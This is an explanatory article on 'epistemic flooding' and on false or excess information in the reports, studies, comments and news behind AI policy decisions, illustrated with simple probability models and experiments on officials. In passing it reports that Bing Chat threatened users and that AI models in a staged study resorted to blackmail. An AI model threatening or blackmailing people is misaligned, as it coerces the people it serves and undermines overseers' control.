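# Epistemic flooding: misinformation in the information used for AI policy and safety decisions

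## What epistemic flooding is and where AI decisions get their information

Epistemic flooding occurs when people routinely face more information than they can check carefully ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). The philosopher Glenn Anderau introduced the term in 2023 to describe social media, where a person can see more claims in an hour of scrolling than they could fact-check in a full day. People who make decisions about artificial intelligence work under similar pressure. A legislator voting on an AI bill, a county board considering a data center permit, and a company committee deciding whether to release a new model all depend on reports, studies, testimony and news that they have little time to verify. Some of that material is false, but this is a separate problem from having too much of it, and a decision-maker can face either problem without the other.

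### Anderau's definition

Anderau says epistemic flooding occurs when an environment leaves the people in it "routinely confronted with more information and evidence than they can diligently process". "Routinely" means the excess must be ongoing. Someone who has too much to absorb for a short time suffers something closer to what psychologists call information overload, which Anderau regards as a smaller risk that people must learn to live with. "Confronted" means the information must reach the person in some tangible way. The environment consists of the physical and social facts that affect whether anyone there gains knowledge, so flooding affects a whole community and not only its busiest members. The information doesn't have to be false. Anderau sets no numerical threshold, but offers a rule of thumb that the volume should vastly exceed the person's capacity and that doubtful cases shouldn't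 be called flooding.

Anderau's main illustration is an invented woman, Leila, who scrolls through three social media platforms for an hour a day. In the first version of the story, her friends post accurate news about who won a presidential election. Leila does not care about the election and barely pays attention to the posts, but after seeing several she holds a correct belief about the winner. In the second version, her friends post false anti-vaccine stories. She had no interest in the topic and mostly sees the headlines, yet she comes to believe that she should not take the Covid-19 vaccine. Leila behaves the same way in both versions, so if she did nothing wrong when she absorbed the truth, it is hard to blame her for absorbing the falsehood. Anderau suggests that she might well have caught the fake stories if she had been looking into vaccines on purpose, in a quieter environment.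 The story is a thought experiment and does not show how often this happens.

An anonymous reviewer objected that the definition is too broad. Nobody in a busy café can follow every conversation, so every busy café would count as flooded, and something so common is hardly worrying. Anderau replies that a café visit is brief and that background talk does not confront anyone. Anderau would call the café flooded if the neighbouring tables were so loud that a customer had to struggle not to listen, and if this went on for a long time.

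### The two harms

Flooding can lead readers to screen information less carefully, which makes them more likely to pick up false beliefs. Accurate but useless material can also crowd out the facts they need. Repetition can mislead even when each item is true, because someone who keeps seeing the same correct opinion may overestimate how many people hold it. An official who judges public opinion by the public comments they receive runs this risk.

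The other harm is to people's freedom to inquire. Most of us check very little of what we hear in any environment, but ordinarily a person who hears an odd claim is free to stop and look into it. In a flooded environment, people have less of that freedom because there is too much else to process. The quantity of information alone causes this loss, so it arises even when everything a person receives is true. Anderau grants that a steady supply of accurate, useful information might justify the loss, but still counts it as a harm.

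A second objection from the reviewers to this claim is that a reader in a flood can still give any single item as much care as before, just as a customer who cannot eat every cake in a shop is still free to pick one. Anderau replies that looking at a cake adds no calories, whereas passing exposure to a claim leaves a trace in the mind. That reply works only if passive exposure has such an effect, so part of the case for the second harm depends on a disputed psychological claim.

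Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* that, under US law, a federal agency that proposes a rule must consider the comments it receives before it issues the final version. The agency therefore can't choose which comments to consider.

### Whether exposure produces belief

Two models of how people form beliefs, named after Descartes and Spinoza, have long been in dispute. In the Cartesian model, people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. In the Spinozan model, people believe a statement when they first meet it, and need further effort to assess and reject it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert revived the Spinozan view with experiments in the early 1990s. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defended it at length in 2014, and Uwe Peters argued against Mandelbaum in 2017. If the Spinozan model is right, flooding is directly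 dangerous, because flooded readers can't spare the effort that disbelief requires.

Anderau leaves the question open and suggests two alternatives. Leila may have stored the information without believing it, or she may have formed an "alief", the philosopher Tamar Gendler's word for an automatic, associative reaction that falls short of belief but can still influence behaviour. A vague unease about vaccines could keep Leila from the clinic just as a firm belief could. Both alternatives make the argument much easier to accept but also much less alarming, because they require only that a headline leaves some trace in the reader's mind, not that it creates a belief.

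Other work casts doubt on whether exposure is enough. *Fake News!* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2023), a review of the philosophy of misleading content, treats the matter as unsettled and describes two kinds of explanation. One is based on character. In a survey by Meyer and colleagues, the strongest correlate of false beliefs about Covid-19 was a person's score on a scale of intellectual vices such as indifference to the truth. The other is based on trust. Most of what people know comes from others, so what they accept depends heavily on whom they rely on. Anderau also acknowledges evidence that people are remarkably good at spotting fake news, but responds that such studies present the story to an attentive reader, unlike Leila.

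That response applies to officials in some situations but not others. A committee analyst who reads a report to brief a senator is attentive and has a question in mind, which puts them in a much better position than Leila, but the same analyst skimming headlines on the train home is in Leila's position. Anderau's argument therefore applies more easily to what decision-makers absorb in passing than to the documents they study.

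### Flooding, contamination and the words for false information

An information pool is the body of reports, studies, testimony, comments and news that a decision-maker draws on. It is contaminated if it contains false, fabricated or misleading items. If a regulator receives ten thousand accurate comments and has three staff to read them, its pool is flooded but not contaminated. A planning board with weeks to read a single consultant's report isn't facing a flood, but its pool is contaminated if the report gives the wrong figure for water use. The board could catch that error by checking more carefully. The regulator's problem is volume, so neither more careful checking nor removing false items would solve it. When a pool is both flooded and contaminated, each problem makes the other worse, because the flood uses up the attention that would have caught the false items.

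Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. Some writers use "misinformation" only for honest error, but Weatherall and O'Connor give good reasons to prefer the broad use. The intent behind a claim can change as people repeat it. One person may claim that sunspots drive climate change while knowing that they do not, and a listener may believe it and pass it on. The effect on the next listener is the same. Likewise, a made-up statistic distorts a permit decision equally whether it came from a lobbyist or a careless intern.

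Content can also mislead without being false. Weatherall and O'Connor give the example of someone who reports that a respected medical journal, the *Lancet*, published an article linking vaccines and autism. The journal did publish it, but the statement leaves out that the journal retracted the article in 2010 and that hundreds of later studies failed to find the link. Checking only whether each sentence is true would not catch this.

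Some epistemic flooding is deliberate. In 2016 Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, described a Russian style of propaganda as a "firehose of falsehood". Its operators try to overwhelm an audience with the quantity of messages, even when the individual messages are not very convincing. It is also possible to flood on purpose without lying. Jessica Pepp and two colleagues argued in 2022 that filling a public conversation with irrelevant news can make that conversation resistant to knowledge. Fact-checking would not counter such a campaign, because the news would be true.

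### Carrying the idea over to AI policy

Anderau's argument about epistemic flooding covers only social media. Anderau thinks flooding also happens offline, but leaves that for later work. Applying the term to a regulator's office or a legislature therefore extends the account. No writer on AI governance appears to have used the term in Anderau's sense, though several have come close.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) use the most similar term, "agentic flooding", in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They define it as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service that AI agents cause and that substantially strains the service. They collected 84 likely cases from 11 jurisdictions. In 58 of them, government officials attributed the surge to AI, though the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot establish that the officials were right.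 The concept only partly overlaps with Anderau's. A one-month wave of AI-written requests would be agentic flooding, but it would not meet Anderau's definition, which includes the word "routinely". A safety regulator whose staff can never keep up with the research would meet Anderau's definition even if AI agents wrote none of that research. Schmitz and colleagues also measure strain on an office, such as backlogs and missed deadlines, rather than what its staff end up believing.

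The legal idea of information capture is closer in substance. Wagner (2010) argued in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that participants in US rulemaking can gain control of a decision by supplying too much information. Congress and the courts never required anyone to filter this information, and the incentives favour excess. Information capture adds a motive that Anderau's definition leaves out, because somebody benefits from the flood.

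Writers on AI risk tend to describe the supply of information. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that AI can produce plausible content orders of magnitude faster than people can verify it, and *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) treats overload as a governance crisis in its own right. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) suggest that humanity's ability to handle AI and other dangers may depend on how well its institutions withstand damage to collective knowledge. The three mechanisms they single out are manipulation, delegating thinking to machines, and feedback loops between people and AI, and they do not include the sheer volume of information. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) catalogue 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks in *The AI Risk Repository*. Their misinformation heading covers false or misleading information and the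 pollution of the information ecosystem, which they describe in terms of personalised misinformation and filter bubbles, but it also leaves out sheer volume, such as more accurate material than readers can keep up with.

### The pools behind AI decisions

Decision-makers get most of what they know about AI from seven sources: company reports, model evaluations, research papers, testimony, public comments, the press and chatbots. These sources differ in who supplies the information and how easily outsiders can check it.

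Developers know more than anyone about their own systems, and some official decisions start from what they disclose. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when training a model takes more than a set amount of computing power, and the Commission uses that notice to decide whether to class the model as a systemic risk. Developers can supply too much information, but the usual problem with company reports is that they leave things out. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft never published a report on why Bing Chat, its 2023 web assistant, threatened some of its users.

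Model evaluations test what a system can do and how it behaves. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than earlier models because its tests could not rule out that the model would seriously help someone make, for example, biological weapons. Such decisions depend on the quality of the tests, and tests often don't measure what their names suggest. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and others, which found that many benchmarks for harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability.

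A lack of research can affect a decision. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of proof blocks the rules that would produce the evidence. A single paper can still reach many policymakers. *Best practices already exist*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, says the author's group featured the "agentic misalignment" paper in most of its presentations to policymakers. In that paper, AI models in staged scenarios resorted to blackmail.

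More than 100 independent experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is meant to spare officials from reading the raw literature. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI advances quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers can face this shortage of evidence and a flood of information at the same time, with thousands of pages to read but very few that settle anything.

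Lawmakers get some of their information in person, through testimony and private briefings. Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 then chose to lend their names to its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. The count of 112 comes from ControlAI and doesn't show how many of those lawmakers already agreed with the campaign before they were briefed.

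Public comments are the easiest of these sources for outsiders to inspect. Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 of them from 40 federal requests on AI, each of which led to a government response such as a guidance document or a report. That averages about 340 per request, though some requests draw thousands. The researchers set aside 10,452 comments as too short to hold much substance, and after further exclusions analysed 2,664. A person can read a few hundred short comments, so many of these dockets would not count as flooded under Anderau's rule about doubtful cases. Checking the comments is harder, because the 2,664 analysed contained 4,451 citations to research articles, and 41.9% of those were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review when the comment was submitted.

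Businesses cited less evidence than universities, civil society groups, trade associations or government bodies did in comments of equal length, which doesn't look like Wagner's information capture. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture a regulator. They add that industry has an enormous advantage in the media, lobbying and congressional testimony, where nobody has made a comparable count.

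News reports provide information faster than any docket does. Microsoft capped the length of Bing Chat conversations in the same week of February 2023 that newspapers printed the chatbot's stranger exchanges with users. Microsoft could also consult its own logs, which a legislator reading the same stories did not have.

Chatbots are the newest place officials get information. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded to the surge by adopting their own AI tools. Some British planning authorities, for example, use them to gauge sentiment in large numbers of comments on local plans, which govern what people may build and where. In most of these cases, the tool handles a single step. But an official who asks a chatbot a factual question gets an answer assembled from papers, news stories and company pages, so the same false claim can appear twice and seem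 to come from two separate sources.

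## How false and excess claims distort a judgment

Too many claims, or too many false ones, can lead a careful and honest official to the wrong conclusion. The simple arithmetic below shows how. Its numbers are hypothetical, except for those credited to a named work.

### Checking only some of the claims

Suppose an office receives 50 claims a week, 40 true and 10 false. Its staff can check 25, which they choose at random, and a check always reveals whether a claim is true. In an average week they confirm 20 true claims, refute 5 false ones and leave the other 25 unchecked.

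A lenient office accepts every claim its staff have not refuted. It accepts 45 claims a week, of which 5 (11%) are false. If another 450 false claims arrive each week, the staff still check 25, but on average only 2 of those are true. They refute the other 23, and the office accepts the remaining 477, of which 437 (about 92%) are false.

A strict office accepts only claims its staff have confirmed, so it accepts no false ones, however many arrive. But after the flood, its staff confirm 2 of the 40 true claims instead of 20, so the office makes its decisions with a tenth of the accurate information it had before.

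In general, if T true claims and F false claims arrive and the staff can check C of them, they check a share c = C/(T + F). False claims then make up F(1 − c)/(T + F(1 − c)) of what the lenient office accepts, and the strict office confirms cT true claims. The flood cuts c from 50% to 5%, and would do so even if every added claim were true.

| Claims received in a week | False share of what the lenient office accepts | How many of the original 40 true claims the strict office confirms |
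|---|---|---|
| 40 true, 10 false | 11% | 20 |
| The same, plus 450 false | 92% | 2 |
| The same, plus 450 true but irrelevant | 2% | 2 |

Irrelevant true claims harm the strict office as much as false ones do, which fits Anderau's point that a flood need not contain anything false. The lenient office's error rate falls in the last row only because the extra true claims increase the total. It still accepts nearly all of the original 10 false claims.

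An office could also insist on checking everything and let the claims wait. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a model of academic journals, treats human review as a queue in which the expected time to clear an item is 1/(μ − M), where μ is the number of items reviewers can handle per week and M is the average number that arrive. With a capacity of 25, a claim takes a fifth of a week when 20 arrive, a full week when 24 arrive, and ten weeks when 24.9 arrive. Once arrivals reach capacity, the backlog grows without end. The paper uses the queue as a convenient approximation of how delay builds up, not as a description of any particular workflow. A committee that has to vote before the queue clears will vote with some claims still unchecked.

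The most damaging assumption in the office example is that staff choose what to check at random. *Epistemic Throughput* (Lei You, 2026) analyses a reader who can glance at many records but verify only a few. Random checks find useful records only as often as they occur in the pool, which is 8% of the time in the flooded office. Suppose a quick glance lets through 80% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 32 true claims and 46 false ones, so 25 checks confirm about 10 true claims instead of 2. A less accurate glance that lets through 60% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones raises the number only to about 3.

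In You's model, the share of checks that find something useful can reach at most about p plus a constant times √(JK/B), where p is the share of useful records, J measures how informative the screening glance is, K is the number of records screened and B is the number verified. Screening four times as many records can therefore double the boost over p, though the gain is much smaller if few records stand out clearly from the rest. This is more hopeful than the office example, but it assumes that the share of useful records stays the same as the pool grows and that nobody tailors false records to pass the screen, and a hostile flood breaks both assumptions.

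Even without hostile senders, screening can stop working when good-looking material becomes easy to produce. Kusumegi and colleagues found in 2025 that more sophisticated writing was associated with a lower chance of later publication among scientific manuscripts written with the help of language models, but with a higher chance among those written without it. An editor who used sophisticated writing as a sign of quality would therefore tend to favour the weaker papers among those written with a model's help.

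*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models peer review in which researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only how ambitious it is. Ambitious work used to take too much effort for weak researchers to imitate. As AI makes it easier, the editor has to demand ever more ambitious projects to tell strong researchers from weak ones, and these projects take longer to review. Beyond some point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if the editor always chooses the best available policy. Reviewers then volunteer less time, because they decide how much to give based on how much good it does. If the editor could see quality directly, easier production would never reduce verified knowledge, so the loss comes from hidden quality and not from volume alone.

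Reviewers have become harder to recruit. Achim cites figures from a large submission system in which people accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But six ecology and evolution journals saw a similar decline from 2003 to 2015, long before generative AI, so the trend is weak evidence for the model. Regulators also differ from reviewers because their staff are salaried and can't simply stop volunteering.

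### Evidence that loses its force

Officials rarely find out for certain whether a claim is true. Reading a report usually just makes them somewhat more or less confident. How much their confidence should change depends on the report's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update, an official takes the odds they gave the claim before reading the report and multiplies them by this ratio.

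Suppose a county official wants to know whether a proposed data center will strain the local water supply. In their reports, consultants predict a strain for 90% of the projects that will cause one and 20% of the projects that won't. The likelihood ratio of such a prediction is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. An official who starts at 50%, or even odds, should move to odds of 4.5 to 1, or about 82%, after reading a report that predicts a strain.

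Now suppose that half of all such reports are fabrications that always say yes. If the project will strain the supply, a report says yes 95% of the time, because all of the fabricated reports and 90% of the genuine ones do. If it won't, a report still says yes 60% of the time. The ratio drops to 0.95/0.6, about 1.6, and an official who knows about the fabrications raises their estimate only from 50% to 61%. With a fabricated share f, the ratio is (f + 0.9(1 − f))/(f + 0.2(1 − f)), which approaches 1 as f approaches 1, and at a ratio of 1 a report gives the official no reason to change the estimate.

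The official at 61% has made no mistake. The genuine warnings are as accurate as before, but each one shifts the official's estimate less because it looks the same as the fabricated ones. It now takes four separate reports to shift it at least as far as one used to.

An official who hasn't heard about the fabrications moves to 82% on a report that justifies only 61%. Someone who believes that half the reports are fake when none are makes an equally large error in the other direction, stopping at 61% on a sound warning that justifies 82%. That suspicion helps anyone who wants to dismiss true information as fake, a benefit known as the "liar's dividend".

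These numbers assume that fabricators always say yes. A no is therefore never fabricated, and it still lowers the official's estimate from 50% to 11%. Fabricating evidence for a conclusion thus makes informed readers less likely to accept it, so someone who wanted regulators to ignore warnings about AI could fabricate many warnings. The numbers also assume that the official can't spot fakes. If the official found and discarded half of the fabrications, a yes would still raise the estimate to only 67%.

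### Copies mistaken for independent sources

Suppose the same official receives five genuine reports, all with the answer yes. If five consultants investigated independently, the official can multiply five ratios of 4.5 together, which gives about 1,845 and raises a 50% belief to over 99.9%. But if one consultant investigated and the other four copied the result, the copies add no evidence and the belief should still be 82%. The official should count only original investigations, so two originals among the five reports would justify a belief of 95%.

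Mistaking copies for independent reports is most dangerous when the claim is false. A single report wrongly supports a false claim one time in five, and an official who counts five copies of it as independent will then be more than 99.9% sure of the falsehood. Five independent reports would all be wrong only about one time in 3,000.

The calculation assumes that the copies add no evidence, which is often too strict. A newspaper that rechecked the consultant's figures before printing them has added some, so the right answer may lie between 82% and 99.9%. The official usually can't tell where, because writers reword what they borrow and don't always name the source. Tracing each report to its origin would settle the question, but a flooded office doesn't have the staff time.

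### Misleading with true results

A pool of information can also mislead when every item in it is true. In December 1953, the heads of six US tobacco companies agreed to counter research linking smoking to cancer with other research. The committee they set up sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet highlighting studies favourable to the industry. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to test whether such a strategy could work without fraud.

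In the model, scientists compare two options, such as an established treatment A and a new treatment B. Everyone knows that A works half the time. B is slightly better, with a success rate of, say, 55%, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random level of confidence that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times and share the results with their neighbours in the network. Everyone then updates their confidence by the rules of probability. A run ends when all the scientists are at least 99% sure that B is better, or when they have all settled on A and stopped testing B.

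Weatherall and colleagues then add policymakers, who start out sceptical of B, hear from some of the scientists and run no experiments. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and shows the policymakers only those that make B look worse than A. In many simulations, the scientists correctly settled on B while the policymakers became nearly certain that A was better.

To see why, consider a round in which 20 scientists each try B ten times, one of the settings Weatherall and colleagues used. The average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so each scientist a policymaker hears from contributes, on average, one more success than failure. But about 26% of such studies have more failures than successes by chance. That is about 5.2 studies a round, with an average of three extra failures each, and the propagandist passes on all of them. A policymaker has to hear from 16 of the 20 scientists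 to offset those 16 or so extra failures.

Double counting accounts for part of this, because a policymaker may hear about the same failed study from both the scientist and the propagandist. If policymakers recognised the duplicates, they would break even after hearing from about nine scientists. When Weatherall and colleagues ran the model without double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the overall pattern was similar.

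Larger studies give the propagandist fewer misleading results to share. With 100 trials per study, about 13% of studies mislead, and with 1,000 trials fewer than one in a thousand do. A bigger difference between the treatments also makes misleading results rarer. If B worked 70% of the time, only 5% of the ten-trial studies would mislead. But having more scientists can make things worse if policymakers keep listening to the same number of them, because the extra studies mostly give the propagandist more misleading results. A long scientific debate also helps the propagandist in settings where propaganda outweighs what policymakers hear from scientists.

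In a second version, the propagandist runs honest experiments and publishes only the unfavourable ones. This works best when each study is tiny. A propagandist with funding for 1,000 trials could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish the 450 or so failures. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B, leaving nothing to publish. Even so, Weatherall and colleagues conclude that sharing other people's results often works better than producing new ones, because it costs less and readers can't dismiss independent research as industry-funded.

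A third version replaces the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported two results at random. This balance did not improve policymakers' beliefs in any setting the researchers tried.

The model's main weakness is that its policymakers take the propagandist's results at face value. Someone who knew that a source shares only unfavourable studies could discount them, much as the county official discounted reports that might be fabricated. Weatherall and colleagues suggest this as a defence, but they caution that some sensible-looking rules for discounting can leave a group permanently polarised. The model also has no rival propagandist pushing the other way, and its averages leave out the runs in which the scientists got the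 answer wrong. The model shows that selective sharing can mislead people who reason well from what they see. The case that selective sharing delayed tobacco regulation rests mainly on the industry's own documents.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies already use similar methods. The paper compares how researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook, judged good and bad effects. One internal study of benefits to well-being used a loose test of statistical significance, while joint studies with outside researchers on the 2020 US election used a stricter one. A 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform was not significant under the stricter test but would have been under the looser one. Either test can be defended, but using the loose one for benefits and the strict one for harms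 biases the evidence toward benefits.

Most of their documented cases concern social media. Their evidence on AI is much weaker and consists mainly of companies promoting benefits such as better crop yields and medical diagnoses. But they identify a problem missing from the tobacco model. The scientists in the first version of that model hide nothing, so a policymaker who consulted all of them would see the full record. An AI company can keep unwelcome findings about its own product private, and consulting more outside scientists won't reveal them.

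### Crowding out attention

A sender who wants people to overlook something doesn't have to argue about it. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, studied 43,757 posts that commenters wrote at the government's direction while posing as ordinary citizens. The posts came from the leaked emails of a propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district in southern China. About 80% of them were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Almost none argued with anyone, although most journalists and scholars had assumed that such commenters argue with the government's critics.

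The posts came in bursts, often around moments when officials feared protest. Hours after the 2013 riots in Shanshan, in the western region of Xinjiang, the Zhanggong authorities reported creating hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues estimate that the government produced 448 million such posts a year across the country, including about one in every 178 posts on commercial social media sites.

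The national total is uncertain because it assumes that other places post at a similar rate per internet user to the one district it is based on. King and colleagues also say they can't measure how much the posts distracted anyone. They infer the posts' purpose from their content and timing, and they consider other explanations, such as propaganda workers writing cheerful posts out of habit. One post in 178 would hardly change what a typical reader sees, so if the strategy works, it probably works through the bursts.

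Too many documents can also keep an office with a deadline from seeing a warning, even if every document is accurate. Suppose 50 documents arrive before a permit decision, 5 of them describe the same fault in the plan, and staff have time to read 25 chosen at random. They have a 97% chance of reading at least one of the five. If 450 accurate documents about other matters are added and staff still read only 25, the chance falls to 23%.

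Crowding out can happen without anyone planning it. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, cites a 2023 study of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation. When the bureau released more papers in the same week, each paper received less media attention and later did worse in publication and citations. This is better evidence for crowding out than the Chinese posts, because the researchers could measure what happened to the competing papers.

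*Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload* (2026), which simulates college applicants with AI agents, summarises earlier reviews from fields such as accounting and marketing. These reviews found that more information improves decisions up to a point, then makes them worse. The paper also cites work suggesting that people with limited attention favour negative content and content that fits what they already believe. The permit example leaves out this preference because it assumes officials read at random. If officials first read what they find agreeable, they are most likely to miss warnings that contradict their beliefs.

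### Filtering by reputation

Many real offices start with sources they know instead of choosing their reading at random. Suppose the office that receives 40 true and 10 false claims a week gets 30 of the true claims and 5 of the false ones from known sources, and that the 450 extra false claims all come from strangers. If the office ignores strangers, the flood doesn't affect it, because it has only 35 claims to deal with and can check 25 of them. If it is lenient, less than 5% of what it accepts is false, compared with 92% without the filter. If it is strict, it confirms about 21 true claims instead of 2.

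The office now loses the 10 true claims that unknown sources send every week. These might come from a new researcher, a resident near a building site, or a junior employee who noticed a problem before anyone else. Before the flood, a strict office that checked claims at random would have confirmed five of those 10. After the flood, it would confirm one every two weeks. A flood therefore makes ignoring strangers seem to do little further harm, because the office was already missing nearly all their true claims.

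The preprint server arXiv, where AI researchers commonly post papers before peer review, has tightened a filter of this kind. First-time submitters could previously qualify with an email address from a reputable institution, but since 21 January 2026 they have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). The chair of arXiv's editorial council described the rule as a response to rising numbers of fraudulent submissions. A newcomer with a correct result must now find an endorser too, which is easier for a doctoral student at a large university than for someone working alone.

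In October 2026 arXiv also began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Lawford notes that monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years, to 40,363. The limit treats newcomers and well-known authors alike, so it avoids the drawbacks of judging by reputation. But it works only if authors can tell which of their papers are best, and it would do little against someone who submits under many names.

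Filtering by reputation protects much less against selective sharing, because the people who share misleading selections may be well respected. Weatherall and colleagues note that the most effective propagandists in the historical record were prestigious scientists, often from a different field. Industry money can also help create that prestige. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how a company can fund researchers whose honest work already suits it, which helps them publish more and rise to senior positions. An office that listens only to senior scientists would then hear more from the researchers the company chose to fund.

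## What experiments show about officials and evidence

The officials in the arithmetic above reason perfectly from whatever information they receive. Researchers have tested how several thousand real officials handle evidence, though only one of the main experiments concerns AI policy. Most of the experiments gave officials true information, and the rest mainly used made-up figures with one correct reading. They therefore show how sensitive officials are to evidence, but not how much damage a convincing falsehood would do.

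### Getting a legislator's attention

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and those to the control group only described the think tank. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another, according to a summary in The Living Library, was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

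The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on links to further material, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Both percentages are relative increases, so if 5% of the control offices had responded, a 34% increase would mean a response rate of 6.7%. It also made no difference whether an email presented AI as an ethical or an economic issue.

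Offices engaged more in states with less experience of AI policy. This is worrying because a legislature new to a subject probably has less to check a claim against. But clicks don't measure belief. An office can open a fact sheet and reject it, and the person who clicked may have been an aide. Schiff and Schiff also didn't compare true stories with false ones. Their result shows that careful expert information is no more likely than an anecdote to get a legislator to look.

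Legislators may also respond differently now. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes how AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan at first and then divided along party lines. A legislator who has since taken a side might be less willing to open an email from the other side.

### When research changes a decision

The best evidence that research can change what a government does comes from Brazil, where mayors have wide control over local policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 mayors who were due to attend a convention of the national association of municipalities. The researchers invited a randomly chosen 881 of them to a 45-minute presentation of what studies had found about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Each mayor who came also received a printed summary.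 Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in the municipalities whether they were using such letters.

In the control group, 32% of municipalities were using the policy. Attending the session raised the probability of using it by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, which implies an average effect of about 4 points across everyone invited. That is still a large effect for one short talk, although, unlike AI regulation, the policy was cheap, simple and unlikely to offend a mayor's principles.

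Hjort and colleagues can't be sure that the evidence persuaded the mayors. Some may have just learned that reminder letters exist, and a recommendation that cited no studies might have worked equally well. This matters for contamination because someone trying to mislead the mayors would need a convincing study if mayors respond to evidence, but only a place on the host's programme if they respond to any recommendation from a host they trust.

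A second experiment in Brazil measured officials' beliefs directly. The researchers asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. The officials could then give up some of their lottery tickets for a trip to the United States in exchange for the result of a real study. On average, they offered tickets worth about $36, by the researchers' estimate. Those who saw a result generally moved their guess towards it, but about a quarter didn't change their guess at all. Such people would learn little from accurate research and wouldn't be misled by a fabricated study.

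Evidence can also reach legislators through their colleagues. The political scientist Adam Zelizer described to the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, a field experiment in which about 75 members of a Southern state legislature received briefings on real bills. Lawmakers took cues from their best-informed colleagues, so a briefing could influence people who never received it. Zelizer (2018) studies such cues alongside staff briefings and group deliberation in *Legislating while Learning*. One badly briefed legislator's mistake could presumably spread to many colleagues in the same way, and their positions would then look like independent judgments.

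### When prior views override the numbers

Martin Baekgaard and colleagues chose a more contentious subject than tax reminders: whether public bodies or private companies should provide public services, a question that divides Danish politicians. In November 2014 they emailed all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 took part.

Researchers showed some councillors figures on how many parents were satisfied with two schools, told them the figures were fictitious, and asked which school did better. One school satisfied 84% of parents and the other 75%, but the table gave numbers of parents, so the councillors had to work out the proportions. A parallel version concerned road maintenance. When the providers had neutral names such as "School A" and "School B", between 73% and 77% of councillors answered correctly, and their politics made no significant difference.

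The results changed when the labels identified the providers as public or private. Among councillors with the strongest views, an estimated 84% to 98% read the figures correctly when the figures favoured their side, but only 38% to 61% did when figures requiring the same arithmetic favoured the other side.

The researchers asked the councillors only what the figures showed, so the councillors had no good reason to let other knowledge change their answers. Such knowledge sometimes justifies distrusting a report that conflicts with it. A councillor who has seen twenty good studies of public schools, for example, shouldn't dismiss them because of one table.

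Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to reduce the bias. In another experiment, they gave councillors one, three or five sets of results about rehabilitation after injuries, all pointing the same way. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one set to 50 with five. Most of the growth came from supporters, whose accuracy rose from 77% to 92%, while opponents' accuracy barely changed. The growth was statistically significant only in part of the data, so it is safer to conclude that extra evidence failed to reduce the bias than that it increased it. Sending a sceptical official more reports may therefore achieve very little.

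Unelected staff are supposed to be more neutral. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested 2,878 employees of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development, which then managed British aid. Each saw a table of results designed so that a quick look gives the wrong answer. For example, a table might show that incomes rose in 200 of 300 places that increased the minimum wage and in 80 of 100 places that did not. Incomes rose in more places in the first group, but that was 67% of the group, compared with 80% of the second.

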